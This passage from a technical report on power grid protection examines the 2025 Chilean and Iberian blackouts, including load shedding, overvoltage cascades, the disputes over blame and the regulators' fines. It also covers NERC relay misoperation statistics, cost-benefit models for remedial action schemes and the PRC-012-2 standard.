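Restoring supply took longer than planned, partly because equipment needed for recovery depended on the failed grid. Transelec, the transmission company responsible for coordinating restoration in several regions, lost its control system for monitoring and operating its substations remotely. Transelec (2025), a letter to the coordinator, explains that batteries failed to keep the system running and a fault prevented the backup generator from starting automatically. A second control centre could not take over immediately because of a software problem. Transelec regained the system at 17:39, almost two and a half hours after the blackout.

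Transelec denied that this had delayed recovery, arguing that its staff could operate substations locally and that full restoration came many hours later. The coordinator disagreed. Its records show that Transelec carried out the switching needed to prepare one southern area for restoration between 17:39, the minute the control system returned, and 19:02. The records don't rule out earlier local work, but they show that important steps were unfinished when the system came back.

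Power stations caused delays too. The failure study assessed 38 units or groups of units that were supposed to start without outside power. Eighteen performed correctly, 15 were late or failed at least once, and five never connected. Velar reports that 90% of demand from households and other regulated customers was restored in nine hours, and that all demand returned within 24 hours.

### The dispute over responsibility

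ISA acknowledged the day after the blackout that an event on its subsidiary Interchile's line had started it, according to Primicias' *Estas fueron las causas del apagón masivo en Chile*. Interchile called the protection's operation "unexpected and unforeseen" and told the coordinator that nobody had done maintenance on the line's protection or communications in the previous 24 months.

The coordinator found that Interchile had worked on the protection without requesting permission or considering the risk described in the manual. The coordinator therefore had no opportunity to reduce the flow first or postpone the work. It also said, in an account published by AméricaEconomía, that Interchile's control centre had not warned that the protection might operate wrongly, so there was no reason to depart from normal operation.

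What happened may have been "unexpected" to Interchile's staff, but that does not answer the coordinator's objection. Siemens had published the warning, and asking for permission would have given someone outside the repair team a chance to consider it. Still, the failure of one line owner's procedure does not explain why both islands collapsed.

In August 2025, Chile's electricity regulator, the Superintendencia de Electricidad y Combustibles (SEC), brought charges against the coordinator's board and eight companies. It accused the board of failing in its duty of oversight by allowing 1,800 MW on the line, above a reference value of 1,600 MW, according to 24 Horas' *Apagón del 25F* (2026).

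The extra 200 MW may have mattered, because it is close to the lower estimate given above for the island's shortage in its last seconds. But the full-compliance simulations indicate that the grid could probably have survived the loss even at the actual flow. After the blackout, the coordinator became much more cautious and limited the combined flow on the 500 kV and 220 kV routes to about 800 MW, which increased the use of thermal power stations and the curtailment of other generation, according to DNV's *Power Markets Weekly*.

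Rahmann's team criticised the regulator as well. They suggested that companies had broken the technical rules so widely because penalties were too weak to deter them, the SEC took too little action, or the coordinator reported violations poorly. They also found that the SEC and the coordinator worked together too little.

The SEC first fined Transelec, Interchile and the coordinator, according to CNN Chile's *SEC posterga hasta julio alza en cuentas de luz*. It later fined CGE Transmisión and Engie about 4.2 billion pesos each for failing to maintain backup equipment for their control systems, bringing the total to more than 29 billion pesos (about $30 million), according to TVR's *Corte de luz*. It also confirmed separate fines on Engie and Generadora Metropolitana, according to Morel's *SEC multa a dos empresas de energía*. These companies own Pampa Camarones and Nueva Renca, two of the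 plants whose underfrequency settings broke the grid code, though the fines may have had another basis.

Chile's consumer agency had already filed a class action against Interchile and Transelec in March 2025. It sought compensation for customers and based its case partly on the failure study, according to Radio Antillanca's *Sernac demanda colectivamente a empresas eléctricas causantes del mega apagón de febrero* (2025).

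In October 2026 the departing chair of the coordinator's board, Juan Carlos Olmedo, said the blackout should never have happened. He pointed to a plan of 20 measures to contain the effects of future disturbances. A month later the Santiago Court of Appeals annulled the fines of about 20 million pesos each on Olmedo and four other board members. The court called the charges "unacceptably vague and diffuse" because the SEC had not specified what each member had done or failed to do, or how that had contributed to the blackout.

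According to *Apagón del 25F* (Peña, 2026), the court also held that the board could not reasonably be blamed for failing to act on an unforeseeable risk that nobody had pointed out. This reasoning is easier to accept for the accidental trip during an unannounced repair than for the loss of both circuits, which the coordinator's own defence plan had covered since 2020. One judge, Jenny Book, dissented, arguing that the risks were known beforehand and called for stronger safeguards.

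## Spain and Portugal, April 2025: load shedding during a collapse caused by high voltage

Mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power at 12:33 on April 28, 2025, after rising voltage had disconnected one group of power stations after another. Load shedding, which disconnects customers when frequency falls, operated in both countries but did not stop the collapse. Frequency was falling because high voltage kept disconnecting generators, and disconnecting customers could not prevent that. In Chile two months earlier, overvoltage had helped bring down the northern island, but only after a main line had tripped. Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica, found no short circuit or switching error that started the Spanish collapse.

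A panel of 49 experts from European grid operators and regulators published its final report on the blackout in March 2026. The panel's briefing, ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), describes the blackout as Europe's most severe in over 20 years and the first caused by overvoltage. More than 50 million people lost electricity, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. Digital Substation puts the lost demand at 25,638 MW in Spain and 5,900 MW in Portugal, together nearly three times the loss in Chile.

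### How voltage can run away upwards

A long high-voltage line both absorbs and supplies reactive power. Its net absorption is

Q = 3 × X × I² − B × V²

where

- Q is the reactive power the line absorbs, in megavars (Mvar);
- X is the line's reactance, in ohms, and I is the current in each phase, in thousands of amps;
- B is its charging susceptance, in siemens, a measure of how strongly the line acts as a capacitor;
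- V is the voltage between phases, in kV.

A hypothetical 400 kV line about 150 km long might have a series reactance of 42 ohms and a shunt susceptance of 0.0006 siemens. At 1,000 amps, it absorbs 126 Mvar of reactive power and supplies 96, so it lowers voltage slightly. At 500 amps, it absorbs only 32 Mvar and supplies 96, so it raises voltage. Reducing the flow on long lines therefore tends to raise voltage.

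Most Spanish wind and solar plants also absorbed reactive power, but at a fixed power factor, so their absorption stayed in proportion to their output regardless of voltage. At a power factor of 0.98, a plant absorbs about 0.2 Mvar for every megawatt it generates. If such plants reduce their output by 500 MW, the grid loses about 100 Mvar of absorption, even if voltage is already too high.

When a plant trips, the grid loses all of its absorption at once, and the lines that carried its power become more lightly loaded. Both effects raise the voltage at neighbouring plants, whose own protection may then trip them. Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, express the condition for the next trip as a ratio:

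K = S × Q_lost / (n × h)

where

- Q_lost is the absorption that disappears with the first plant;
- S is the rise in grid voltage near the second plant for each Mvar lost;
- n is the ratio of the second plant's transformer, with both voltages expressed as fractions of normal;
- h is the margin between the voltage at the second plant's relay and the relay's trip setting.

A relay with no time delay trips its plant if K reaches 1. The reactive power that plant was absorbing becomes the next Q_lost, and the remaining plants already have smaller margins. The cascade continues until no plants with small margins remain or other equipment absorbs enough reactive power to stop it.

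Engineers had paid more attention to the opposite danger, a collapse in which heavy demand lowers voltage. *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (Bialek, 2026) reports that grid codes required wind and solar plants to stay connected through sudden voltage dips, but that researchers had studied overvoltage much less.

### The half-hour before the collapse

Just after noon, power and voltage began to swing 0.63 times a second. Red Eléctrica's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025) traces this oscillation to a solar plant in Badajoz province, probably to a fault in its controls. A slower oscillation followed at 12:19, in which Iberian generators swung against those in eastern Europe. Voltage fell as low as 375 kV on parts of the 400 kV grid.

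The operators followed a protocol they had agreed with France. They reconnected ten or eleven lines (accounts differ) to strengthen the network, and they cut exports to France to reduce the flow across the network. They also switched off some shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, because voltage was low. These measures stopped the oscillations but raised voltage, because the reconnected lines supplied reactive power, fewer reactors were absorbing it, and the other lines carried less current. *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes* (2026) also concludes that reconnecting the lines improved damping and worsened the later overvoltage.

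Voltage rose across Spain from 12:22 but stayed within limits, and the operators began switching reactors back on. They also ordered a gas-fired station in Andalusia to start up to help control voltage. The station needed an hour and a half to start, but the grid collapsed at 12:33.

### From the first trip to the separation from France

At 12:32 voltage began to climb faster. Over the next 48 seconds, large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 MW, partly to follow new market schedules. Small solar and wind units, many of them too small for the operator to monitor, also reduced output or disconnected.

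| Time | Event | Generation lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, disconnecting wind and solar plants | 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants at two substations near Badajoz trip | 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants trip in five provinces | 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Frequency falls, Iberia begins to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe, and load shedding starts | Many more plants |
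| 12:33:21 | Relays open the alternating-current lines to France | |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France trips and the grid collapses | All that remained |

The three listed losses add up to 2,010 MW. Red Eléctrica could identify only 834 MW of the third loss, but estimated from the fall in frequency that the full loss was about 1,150 MW. The panel's figure of 928 MW lies between the two.

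According to *The blackout of the Iberian Peninsula on April 28, 2025* (Rouco, 2026), Spain's planning rules required the grid to survive a sudden loss of 3,000 MW after a short circuit. The lost generation alone should therefore not have brought the grid down. The loss of reactive power absorption was more dangerous. The Granada plants had been absorbing 165 Mvar, and when they tripped, voltage at their substation rose from 417.9 kV to about 424 kV.

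At 12:32:00, Spain was exporting about 1,500 MW to France. By 12:33:19.6 it was importing about 3,800 MW as the rest of Europe made up for the lost generation. Spanish and Portuguese generators fell out of step with those in the rest of Europe, and relays disconnected the overhead lines to France two seconds later. This kept the disturbance from spreading beyond Spain and Portugal, except to a small area of southern France.

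The direct-current link kept sending 1,000 MW from Spain to France almost to the end. During the oscillations, the operators had switched it to a constant-power mode, which improved damping but stopped it from adjusting to the flow between the two grids. Once the other lines opened, the link added 1,000 MW to the Iberian shortage.

### Why so many generators tripped early

Spain allowed its 400 kV grid to run at up to 435 kV, while the limit in Portugal and most of continental Europe was 420 kV. According to Power Magazine, generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on when they had entered service. Spain's limit therefore left a margin of only 0 or 5 kV before generators were allowed to disconnect, compared with 15 or 20 kV under a 420 kV limit.

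Even this small margin assumes that owners had set their protection correctly, and many had not. The panel found that some plants' relays had thresholds below the required voltage, and that others tripped instantly instead of waiting for a brief rise to pass. Red Eléctrica adds that owners should have left room above the minimum for measurement errors. In its view, a rule that voltage may reach 435 kV without triggering disconnection does not require plants to disconnect at 435.01 kV. A similar mistake was made at Australian solar farms in 2018, where the minimum time for staying connected was used as the time at which to trip.

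Transformers made it harder to tell how close plants were to tripping. A plant's relay often measures voltage on the plant's side of its transformer, and the transformer's tap changer, which adjusts the ratio between the two sides, typically waits 30 to 120 seconds before each step. Suppose a transformer is set to raise voltage by about 5% because grid voltage was recently low. If grid voltage then rises to 418 kV, or 4.5% above normal, before the tap changer responds, the relay measures about 10% above normal and may trip the plant, although the grid is still 17 kV below its limit.

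Red Eléctrica believes this happened at Granada, where the 400 kV side was well within limits when the transformer tripped. The operator had no record of the tap position and inferred it from the circumstances. It cites an earlier incident that morning, when voltage rose by about 30 kV in five minutes and railway transformers near Zaragoza tripped on their low-voltage side.

The evidence on the next trips is less consistent. Red Eléctrica reported that the voltage near Badajoz was within limits, but Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* cites a reading of 435.4 kV from the panel's earlier factual report. The panel warned that the trip might have affected that reading. The panel also could not establish why most of the plants in the third group disconnected. Some trips were premature, but the evidence does not show that wrong settings caused the whole cascade.

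According to Digital Substation, control-room studies that morning had found the grid secure under the N-1 rule. Such studies usually check line flows and voltages on the transmission grid, so they can miss a relay behind a transformer that is close to its threshold. Albustami and Taha developed a method that calculates the voltage at each relay after a possible trip and predicts which plants would trip next. In simulations on test grids, including one with 2,000 nodes that reproduced the Iberian mechanism, it identified every event that caused a further trip within the seconds it examined. Using it in Spain would require settings and measurements that many owners have not supplied. When a plant's data are too poor, the method classifies the plant as uncertain. This is safer than assuming the plant will stay connected, but it may leave operators with a long list of uncertain plants.

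### What load shedding did to the voltage

Spain's defence plan first disconnected the pumps that move water uphill at hydroelectric storage stations, shedding about 2,000 MW at 49.5 Hz and another 588 MW at 49.3 Hz. Below 49 Hz it disconnected industrial customers and parts of the distribution network, including 1,402 MW of large consumers on the transmission grid.

The pumps had been drawing more power than the first three groups of generators to trip had supplied. In an ordinary shortage of that size, shedding the pumps might have been enough. But generators kept tripping on high voltage, so each reduction in demand was followed by another loss of supply.

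Frequency was falling and the grid was short of generation, so the schemes did not mistake one condition for another, as the S Line scheme had in California and the Portland scheme had in Australia. The panel found that load shedding had met its requirements, and Albustami and Taha specify that this finding covers the transmission level. Red Eléctrica (2025) acknowledged in a press release that it did not have enough information to judge how load shedding had performed in distribution networks. Rooftop solar may have weakened load shedding here, as it had in Chile.

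Several investigators concluded that shedding load pushed voltage higher. According to Bialek, this happened because the disconnected customers had been absorbing reactive power and because the lines that supplied them became more lightly loaded. Red Eléctrica also concluded that the shedding spread the voltage problem from the south into the northern half of Spain. The Spanish government's committee was more cautious, finding in June 2025 that load shedding "may have even contributed" to the rise, according to Industrial News' *Iberia blackout caused by ‘overvoltage’ and ‘chain reaction’ says Spain*. The panel's diagram of causes includes a further loss of reactive absorption from both load and generators.

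Neither Bialek nor Red Eléctrica says how many kilovolts the load shedding added. Its effect would be hard to isolate, because generators tripping in the same few seconds also raised the voltage. The effect may also have differed between regions. Ten minutes before the collapse, Spain's distribution networks were supplying about 760 Mvar to the transmission grid, most of it around Madrid and Valencia. Disconnecting an area that supplies reactive power removes one cause of high voltage, although the lighter load on the lines still raises the voltage.

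The timing limits how much blame load shedding can carry. Overvoltage was widespread before it began, as Albustami and Taha report from the panel's findings. *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026), a blog post that reproduces part of the final report, adds that voltage in Spain was more than 10% above normal for 16 seconds. The shedding started only about five seconds before the collapse, so voltage must have passed that level somewhere before any customers were disconnected. (The European scale for classifying grid incidents counts an overvoltage only after 30 seconds, so Spain's did not officially qualify as a voltage violation.)

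According to Bialek, the investigation also found that blocking the load shedding would not have prevented the blackout. In NERC's terms, the schemes responded as designed, but were ineffective and had an adverse effect.

The panel recommended that defence plans also detect and respond to rapid changes in voltage. Designing such a response will be difficult. Red Eléctrica argues that protection could not have confined the disturbance to one part of Spain, because the grid is too interconnected and nobody could know in advance which substations would be affected. Disconnecting the wrong area could have created a new imbalance in the rest of the grid. Quickly absorbing more reactive power would avoid that risk, provided the equipment is available and connected to automatic controls.

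### The automatic control that Spain lacked

Much of the evidence supports the view that Spain had left too little to automatic systems. Spain's reactors could have absorbed more reactive power, but operators had to switch them by hand. At 12:32 about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected, and the operators could not connect the rest in time because they first had to assess the situation and choose which reactors to use. In France, about half of the reactors can connect automatically when voltage rises quickly.

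The panel concluded that manual control was too slow to limit the voltage in the last 38 seconds. Only generators, direct-current links and certain electronic devices that adjust reactive power continuously could have done so. Automatic reactor control might have helped earlier, since voltage had been climbing for almost a minute before the Granada trip.

Spain's wind and solar plants could also have helped control the voltage. Their inverters can change reactive power within a few hundred milliseconds, but Spanish rules had them keep a fixed power factor instead of responding to the local voltage. In Portugal, renewable plants larger than 1 MW contribute to voltage control. No generators tripped there before 12:33:18, although Portugal's voltage limit was lower than Spain's.

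Large conventional power stations had automatic voltage regulators, but the rules required little of them. Each station had to match a reactive power target, calculated from the voltage at its connection point, in at least nine of the twelve samples taken each hour. The rules set no response time and no penalty for missing the target. On the morning of April 28, several stations matched it in less than 75% of samples. The panel did not decide whether they had broken the rules, since some may have had exemptions.

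The panel's simulations indicate that a larger reserve of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. More inertia, which some commentators had called for, would not have kept Iberia synchronized with the rest of Europe even at much higher levels, according to passages quoted in UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout*. *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula*, published by heise, lists a lack of automation among the reasons the problem escalated so quickly.

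Automatic equipment still caused much of the damage. A solar plant's controls probably caused the first oscillation, inverters changed output faster than the rest of the grid could adjust, and relays disconnected plants that should have stayed connected. Spain had automated the disconnection of generators, which takes a fraction of a second, but relied on people for much of the voltage reduction, and they needed minutes. Automatic reactors and voltage control would address that delay, but not the badly set relays.

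### The dispute between the grid operator and the generators

Red Eléctrica and the power companies agree that the south of Spain had too little voltage control on April 28, but they disagree about whose fault it was.

Red Eléctrica places most of the responsibility on generators. It says conventional stations, particularly those it relied on in the south and centre, failed to absorb the reactive power they were required to absorb, and several renewable plants tripped improperly. It also found that renewable and similar plants had missed their power factor requirements in about 22% of cases. It describes the blackout as a succession of more than ten failures, far beyond what the N-1 rule requires a grid to survive. Counting these failures separately favours the operator, because many of them had a common cause. Once voltage was high and margins were small, each trip made the next more likely.

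In a study that Endesa and Iberdrola, two of Spain's largest power companies, commissioned from Comillas University, Rouco and others argue that Red Eléctrica had scheduled too few conventional stations in the south and centre. They cite the government committee's finding that only 11 thermal units were running at 12:30, a number not seen on any other day of the year. They also calculate that 35% of the 400 kV network in those areas was disconnected at 9:00, much of it because operators had opened lines to keep voltage down.

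The study estimated how much renewable generation in the south could disconnect before voltage at Carmona, near Seville, ran away:

| Conditions simulated | Generation that could disconnect |
| --- | --- |
| The grid as it was at 12:30 | 1,268 MW |
| With the power stations scheduled two days later, including five gas-fired units in Andalusia | 2,758 MW |
| Without the operator's line and reactor switching after 12:00 | 2,964 MW |

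By the study's count, the losses reached 1,085 MW after the Badajoz trips and 1,635 MW after a large trip in Seville, which took them past the first figure but not the other two. However, the study is preliminary by its own account, and it relied on data from the companies that paid for it. The last row also describes a day that could not have happened just by leaving out the switching, because the operators would have needed some other way to stop the oscillations. Rouco argues that gas-fired units in Andalusia would have helped with that as well, because they have controls that damp oscillations.

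The two accounts could both be true, since Red Eléctrica may have scheduled too few stations and those stations may have absorbed too little reactive power. Bialek adds that a fire had disabled one plant and that its replacement did not connect in time. The panel listed the weak response of conventional stations, the fixed power factor of renewable plants and the manual operation of reactors among the causes, but its mandate excluded assigning liability.

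In April 2026, Spain's competition and markets regulator, the CNMC, opened an investigation into Red Eléctrica for alleged "very serious" breaches of electricity law. The investigation covers how the company scheduled power stations and instructed generators. The CNMC also opened five investigations into each of the large power companies for alleged "serious" breaches. The results of all these investigations were still unknown when Bialek wrote in August 2026.

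In October 2025, Red Eléctrica began authorising renewable plants to control voltage, and further rules followed in 2026. The panel also urged Spain to keep its 400 kV grid between 380 and 420 kV and to automate its reactors, but its recommendations are voluntary.

North Macedonia also had a blackout in 2025, which a separate panel of 18 experts attributed to overvoltage, according to Balkan Green Energy News. The danger therefore does not come only from Spain's voltage limits or its rules for renewable plants. But the two grids may have collapsed in different ways, because lightly loaded lines can raise voltage without a chain of generator trips.

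## How often schemes fail and what the rules require

The five disturbances cannot show how often automatic protection fails, because investigators looked into them only after something had gone wrong. When a scheme trips a generator and the grid keeps running, usually only the scheme's owner writes a report.

NERC's *2025 State of Reliability* (2025) gives a rough indication of how much event reports overstate the rate of misoperation. In 2024, protection systems operated 19,370 times and misoperated 1,085 times, a rate of 5.6%. That year, 60 disturbances on the North American transmission grid met the criteria for NERC's event analysis, and 34 of them (57%) involved a misoperation. Most of the year's misoperations had no part in those 34 disturbances, even if each disturbance involved several.

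Successes do sometimes get into the literature. Vaiman and colleagues describe how load shedding helped save the continental European grid in 2006, though this success is on record only because it began as a major failure. A German operator had taken a line out of service without properly checking the N-1 rule. Another line, whose two owners had given it different relay settings, then tripped and started a cascade that split the grid into three parts. In the two parts that were short of generation, operators restored normal frequency within 20 minutes by shedding load and rescheduling generators. The third part had too much generation and took longer because wind farms that had tripped reconnected unexpectedly.

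Counting the operations of remedial action schemes is harder. Vaiman and colleagues list several reviews of how schemes have performed worldwide, including those by Anderson and LeReverend in 1996 and an IEEE working group in 2009. They also list a 2010 study of the schemes' limits and risks by PSERC, a research centre run by US universities. All of these predate the five disturbances. Such surveys also depend on owners to report on their own schemes. Owners have a reason not to report embarrassing failures, and they may not notice a failure when a scheme operates needlessly but does no visible harm.

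Failure rates are also hard to estimate from few operations. If a scheme has worked all ten times it has operated, its chance of failure per operation could still be as high as 26%, because a scheme with that failure rate would work ten times in a row about 5% of the time (0.74 to the power of 10). Showing with the same confidence that the chance is below 1% would take about 300 operations in a row without a failure, and a scheme that guards against rare events may never operate that often. Combining the records of many schemes gives a larger sample, but NERC describes each scheme as unique, so an average may be a poor guide to any one of them.

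### Misoperation rates for ordinary protection

Much better figures exist for ordinary relays. NERC's counts cover all six of its regions:

| Year | Operations | Misoperations | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | 18,296 | 1,170 | 6.4% |
| 2021 | 17,454 | 1,172 | 6.7% |
| 2022 | 17,809 | 1,154 | 6.5% |
| 2023 | 17,871 | 1,118 | 6.3% |
| 2024 | 19,370 | 1,085 | 5.6% |

The misoperation rate fell in 2024 mostly because operations rose by 8%, while misoperations fell by only 3%. Had operations stayed at their 2023 level, the 2024 rate would have been 6.1%. Lightning and falling trees give relays more faults to clear correctly, so the rate can be lower in a stormy year than in a calm one.

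Something like this happened in the northeastern region, which includes Ontario. Its misoperation rate rose from 8.3% in 2023 to 12.3% in 2024, nearly three times the rate in Texas. Operations fell by 11%, which NERC thinks may reflect better weather, better control of vegetation or investment in equipment. Misoperations rose by about a third, from 145 to 191. NERC attributes part of the increase to flooding, repeated misoperations of equipment that owners had not yet fixed, and one company's decision to change its reporting criteria.

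NERC's 2026 edition, announced in June, covers 2025. According to the American Public Power Association (2026), it reports measurable improvements in reliability but also new risks that are shrinking the margin for error. Regional figures suggest that misoperation rates changed little in 2025. In the west, the rate was 4.3% in the last quarter of the year (53 misoperations in 1,223 operations), according to WECC's *Indicator Dashboard Report Q4 2025*, compared with 4.55% for all of 2024. Bernhagen's *Addressing Misoperations Risk Through Data Quality, Outreach, and Collaboration* gives a rate of nearly 6% for the Midwest in 2024 and projects a similar rate for 2025.

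Incorrect settings and relay failures are the most common causes across the continent. In the west, settings accounted for 41% of misoperations in 2024 and relay failures for 14%, according to WECC's *2024 Misoperations Report* (2025). ReliabilityFirst's *2025 Misoperation Assessment* (2025), which covers a region in the east, attributes 39% of misoperations in 2020–2024 to human errors in settings, logic, design or work on site, and 44% to equipment. The remaining 17% had unknown or miscellaneous causes, and ReliabilityFirst considers the unexplained ones especially likely to recur because nobody found the problem.

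Sticht (2021) analysed NERC's data on relay misoperations for the US Department of Energy in *Investigation of Misoperations on the North American BPS*, and found that unnecessary trips were by far the largest category. Roughly half happened during a fault somewhere on the grid, and the rest when there was no fault. One would expect unnecessary trips to be the most common error where owners install two relays and let either one open the breaker, as Interchile had in Chile.

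Owners report the data themselves. A committee at ReliabilityFirst reviews each quarter's reports and asks for corrections, but it finds that owners often choose not to make them or forget to update a report after finding the cause. NERC plans to publish its first annual analysis of misoperations by the end of 2026. NERC (2026) describes it as a detailed study for protection engineers rather than another set of metrics.

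None of these rates applies to remedial action schemes. NERC's standard on misoperations, *Protection System Misoperation Identification and Correction* (PRC-004-6), explicitly excludes them. It covers load shedding only where the relays trip part of the bulk grid, so it doesn't cover relays that open local feeders. Owners of covered protection have 120 days after a breaker operates to determine whether their equipment misoperated. Within 60 days of finding a cause, the owner must either plan a correction and consider whether its other protection has the same fault, or explain why no correction would help.

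The 5.6% figure is for ordinary relays and may not hold for remedial action schemes. Their failure rate could be higher, because a scheme often relies on measurements and communication links at several sites, or lower, because owners often duplicate the equipment. The figure also includes some relays that followed their settings exactly, because ReliabilityFirst counts a wrongly chosen setting as a cause of misoperation, even if the engineer chose it because of an inaccurate model.

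### When a scheme does more good than harm

A low failure rate is not enough to justify a scheme, because the two kinds of failure can have very different costs. Take first a last-resort scheme, which sits idle until the grid is close to collapse. Its yearly value, compared with having no scheme, is

V = n × (1 − q) × S − u × C

where

- V is the yearly value of the scheme;
- n is the number of real emergencies per year;
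- q is the chance that the scheme fails to act in one;
- S is the loss it prevents when it acts correctly;
- u is the number of needless operations per year;
- C is the average cost of a needless operation.

Suppose real emergencies come once in 20 years, the scheme fails in 5% of them, and each correct operation prevents a $500 million loss. The scheme then saves an average of 0.05 × 0.95 × $500 million = $23.75 million a year. Suppose it also operates needlessly once in ten years. Each needless operation costs $1 billion if demand is high enough for it to cause a blackout, and $10 million otherwise.

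| Share of the year when a needless operation causes a blackout | Average cost of a needless operation | Yearly value of the scheme |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | $109 million | +$12.9 million |
| 23% | $238 million | About zero |
| 40% | $406 million | −$16.9 million |

The costs and probabilities are invented, but the 10% in the first row is roughly the share of 2010 in which San Diego's demand was high enough for an accidental operation at San Onofre to cause a collapse. If demand grows until that risk is present for 40% of the year, the scheme does more harm than good, even though the scheme and the reliability of its relays haven't changed. The calculation assumes that needless operations are equally likely at any hour. A scheme that responds to high current is more likely to operate needlessly when demand is high, so its overall effect would be worse than calculated.

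Other schemes let the owner run the grid harder every day, like the one at the invented power station with two lines. The alternative there is a lower limit on output, which is safe but expensive:

V = B − n × [q × D + (1 − q) × A] − u × C

Here B is the yearly value of the extra output, n is the number of line trips per year at high output, D is the cost if the scheme fails to act, and A is the cost of a correct operation, which still disconnects two generating units. Suppose B is $10 million, n is 2, D is $200 million, A is $100,000, and needless operations cost a total of $50,000 a year. If the scheme fails in 1% of cases, it is worth about $5.8 million a year. It stops being worthwhile at a failure rate of about 2.4%.

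Two changes in the grid can also reverse this answer. If the region comes to depend on the station so heavily that losing it would cost $600 million, the same 1% failure rate turns the gain into a loss of about $2.2 million a year. If the owner instead builds a third line, the station no longer needs the scheme, so B falls to zero and the scheme can only cost money.

The two examples also call for opposite designs. Requiring two relays to agree before the scheme acts makes needless operations very rare but adds about one percentage point to the chance of failing to act. For the last-resort scheme, the added failures cost about $250,000 a year, while having fewer needless operations saves almost $11 million. For the power station, the same change costs about $4 million a year and saves at most $50,000. NERC's advice to favour security therefore makes sense for schemes that guard against extreme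 events, but it would be bad advice for one that the grid relies on every day.

The least reliable numbers in such a calculation are usually n and q, because nobody has a long record of the emergencies a last-resort scheme is meant for, and there are few statistics on scheme failures.

### A scheme tested away from its design case

Rangarajan and Roald (2023), in *Optimal Design and Cascading Failure Evaluation of Remedial Action Schemes*, calculated the savings and risks of such a scheme on a standard test grid with 24 nodes and 2,850 MW of demand. They cut the capacity of most lines to 80% so that losing a single line would often overload another. Losing any one of six lines overloaded line 23, so they designed a scheme to protect it.

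Their program chose every generator's output and the scheme's action together, minimising the cost of generation plus penalties for cutting off customers and for tripping generators. It simulated the grid before each line loss, just after it, and after the scheme had acted. The resulting scheme tripped one 155 MW generator whenever line 23 was overloaded. They compared this with two ways of running the grid without a scheme.

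| How operators run the grid | Cost of generation | Line losses that led to a cascade, out of nine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ignore what might happen after a line loss | $61,001 | 9 |
| Rely on the scheme for line 23 | $62,784 | 0 |
| Prevent every overload in advance | $68,197 | 0 |

The scheme was 8% cheaper than prevention and just as safe, as long as demand was exactly what the program had assumed.

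Rangarajan and Roald next kept total demand at 2,850 MW but moved it around the grid. They tried 100 random patterns, first letting demand at each node change by up to about 10%. The program found a workable way to run the generators in 68 of these, and in three of the 68 at least one line loss caused a cascade. When demand at each node could change by up to about half, 55 patterns were workable, and losing line 7 caused a cascade in 27 of them. In 16 of those cases the scheme tripped its generator, but this did not relieve line 23 enough. In the other 11 the overload appeared on lines that the scheme did not monitor, so it never acted. The worst case cut off 1,014 MW, more than a third of all demand.

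These failures came from relying on the scheme. The program no longer kept line flows low in advance for the line losses the scheme covered. It checked that the other generators could replace the one the scheme would trip, but not that tripping it would reduce the flows enough.

A real scheme would probably do better, because planners study more than one pattern of demand. But in other ways the test was easier than real conditions. The model left out voltage and assumed that the grid settled after every trip, so it could not have reproduced the collapse in Spain.

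Rangarajan and Roald suggest either designing schemes for a wider range of demand or recalculating their actions as conditions change. Vaiman and colleagues argued in 2013 that such recalculation would be needed. It would have helped with an outdated scheme like the S Line's, but it makes the scheme depend on live data, so a false switch position like the one in 2017 would make the calculation wrong too.

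### PRC-012-2 and the faults of 2011

NERC's standard for remedial action schemes, PRC-012-2, deals with changing conditions more slowly, through periodic review. The August 2015 draft has nine requirements and gives a reason for each. Before putting a scheme into service or changing its function, the owner must send the design to the reliability coordinator, which has four months to review it against a checklist. The owner must resolve every problem the coordinator finds and get approval. NERC gave this review to reliability coordinators because they have the widest view of the grid and are less likely to have business ties to the owner.

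After that, the transmission planner must re-evaluate each scheme at least every 60 months. The planner checks four things:

- whether the scheme still solves the problem it was built for;
- whether it interacts badly with other schemes or protection;
- whether the grid would stay stable, without a cascade, an overload or unacceptable voltage, if one faulty component set the scheme off by accident;
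- whether the grid would still meet its performance requirements if one component failed when the scheme was needed.

Owners must also analyse each operation, and each failure to operate, within 120 days. If the analysis or the re-evaluation reveals a deficiency, they have six months to submit a plan to correct it and must then carry out the plan. They must test the scheme's equipment every six years, though a correct operation in which every part of the scheme acts also counts as a test. The coordinator must keep a database of schemes and the conditions that set them off. CAISO's operators might have learned about the 8,000-amp threshold on Path 44 from such a database.

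Applied to the two schemes that spread the 2011 blackout, the requirements would have had very different results:

| Requirement in the 2015 draft | S Line scheme | San Onofre scheme |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Review before service or a change of function | Probably not: the grid around it changed, not the scheme | Probably |
| Re-evaluation: does it still solve its problem? | Yes: its original reasons had gone | Probably |
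| Re-evaluation: does it interact badly with other protection? | Probably | Yes: turbine controls and load shedding |
| Re-evaluation: what if one faulty component sets it off? | No | Yes, if one component could do so |
| Re-evaluation: what if one component fails when needed? | No | No |
| Analysis of each operation | Only after it had operated | Only after the blackout |
| Equipment test every six years | No: everything worked | No: everything worked |

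Re-evaluation would have helped most in finding the problem, but only if the planner had chosen the right conditions to test. Discovering that the S Line scheme could trigger the one at San Onofre would have required simulating it with Path 44 already heavily loaded, and there are many such combinations. The interval between evaluations also matters, because a utility that installs a new transformer the month after one evaluation may wait almost five years for the next. NERC noted that planners can act sooner after a major change, but the draft did not require them to.

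The draft also narrowed the test for accidental operation. Under the previous version, the grid had to withstand an accidental operation from any cause about as well as the contingency the scheme was designed for. The draft covers only accidents caused by a single faulty component, so owners can pass by adding safeguards such as voting relays. This is a sensible incentive, but a scheme with two relays that must agree can pass no matter how much damage its operation would do. The test doesn't cover a scheme that operates wrongly but as designed, because no component is faulty.

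NERC assigned each requirement a risk level, which influences the penalty for breaking it. It rated a missed equipment test as high risk and a missed re-evaluation as medium, but given the faults of 2011, the re-evaluation should have the higher rating. The draft also assigned the re-evaluation to transmission planners, although NERC had said their business ties could create a conflict of interest. The coordinator receives the planner's results, which reduces this risk.

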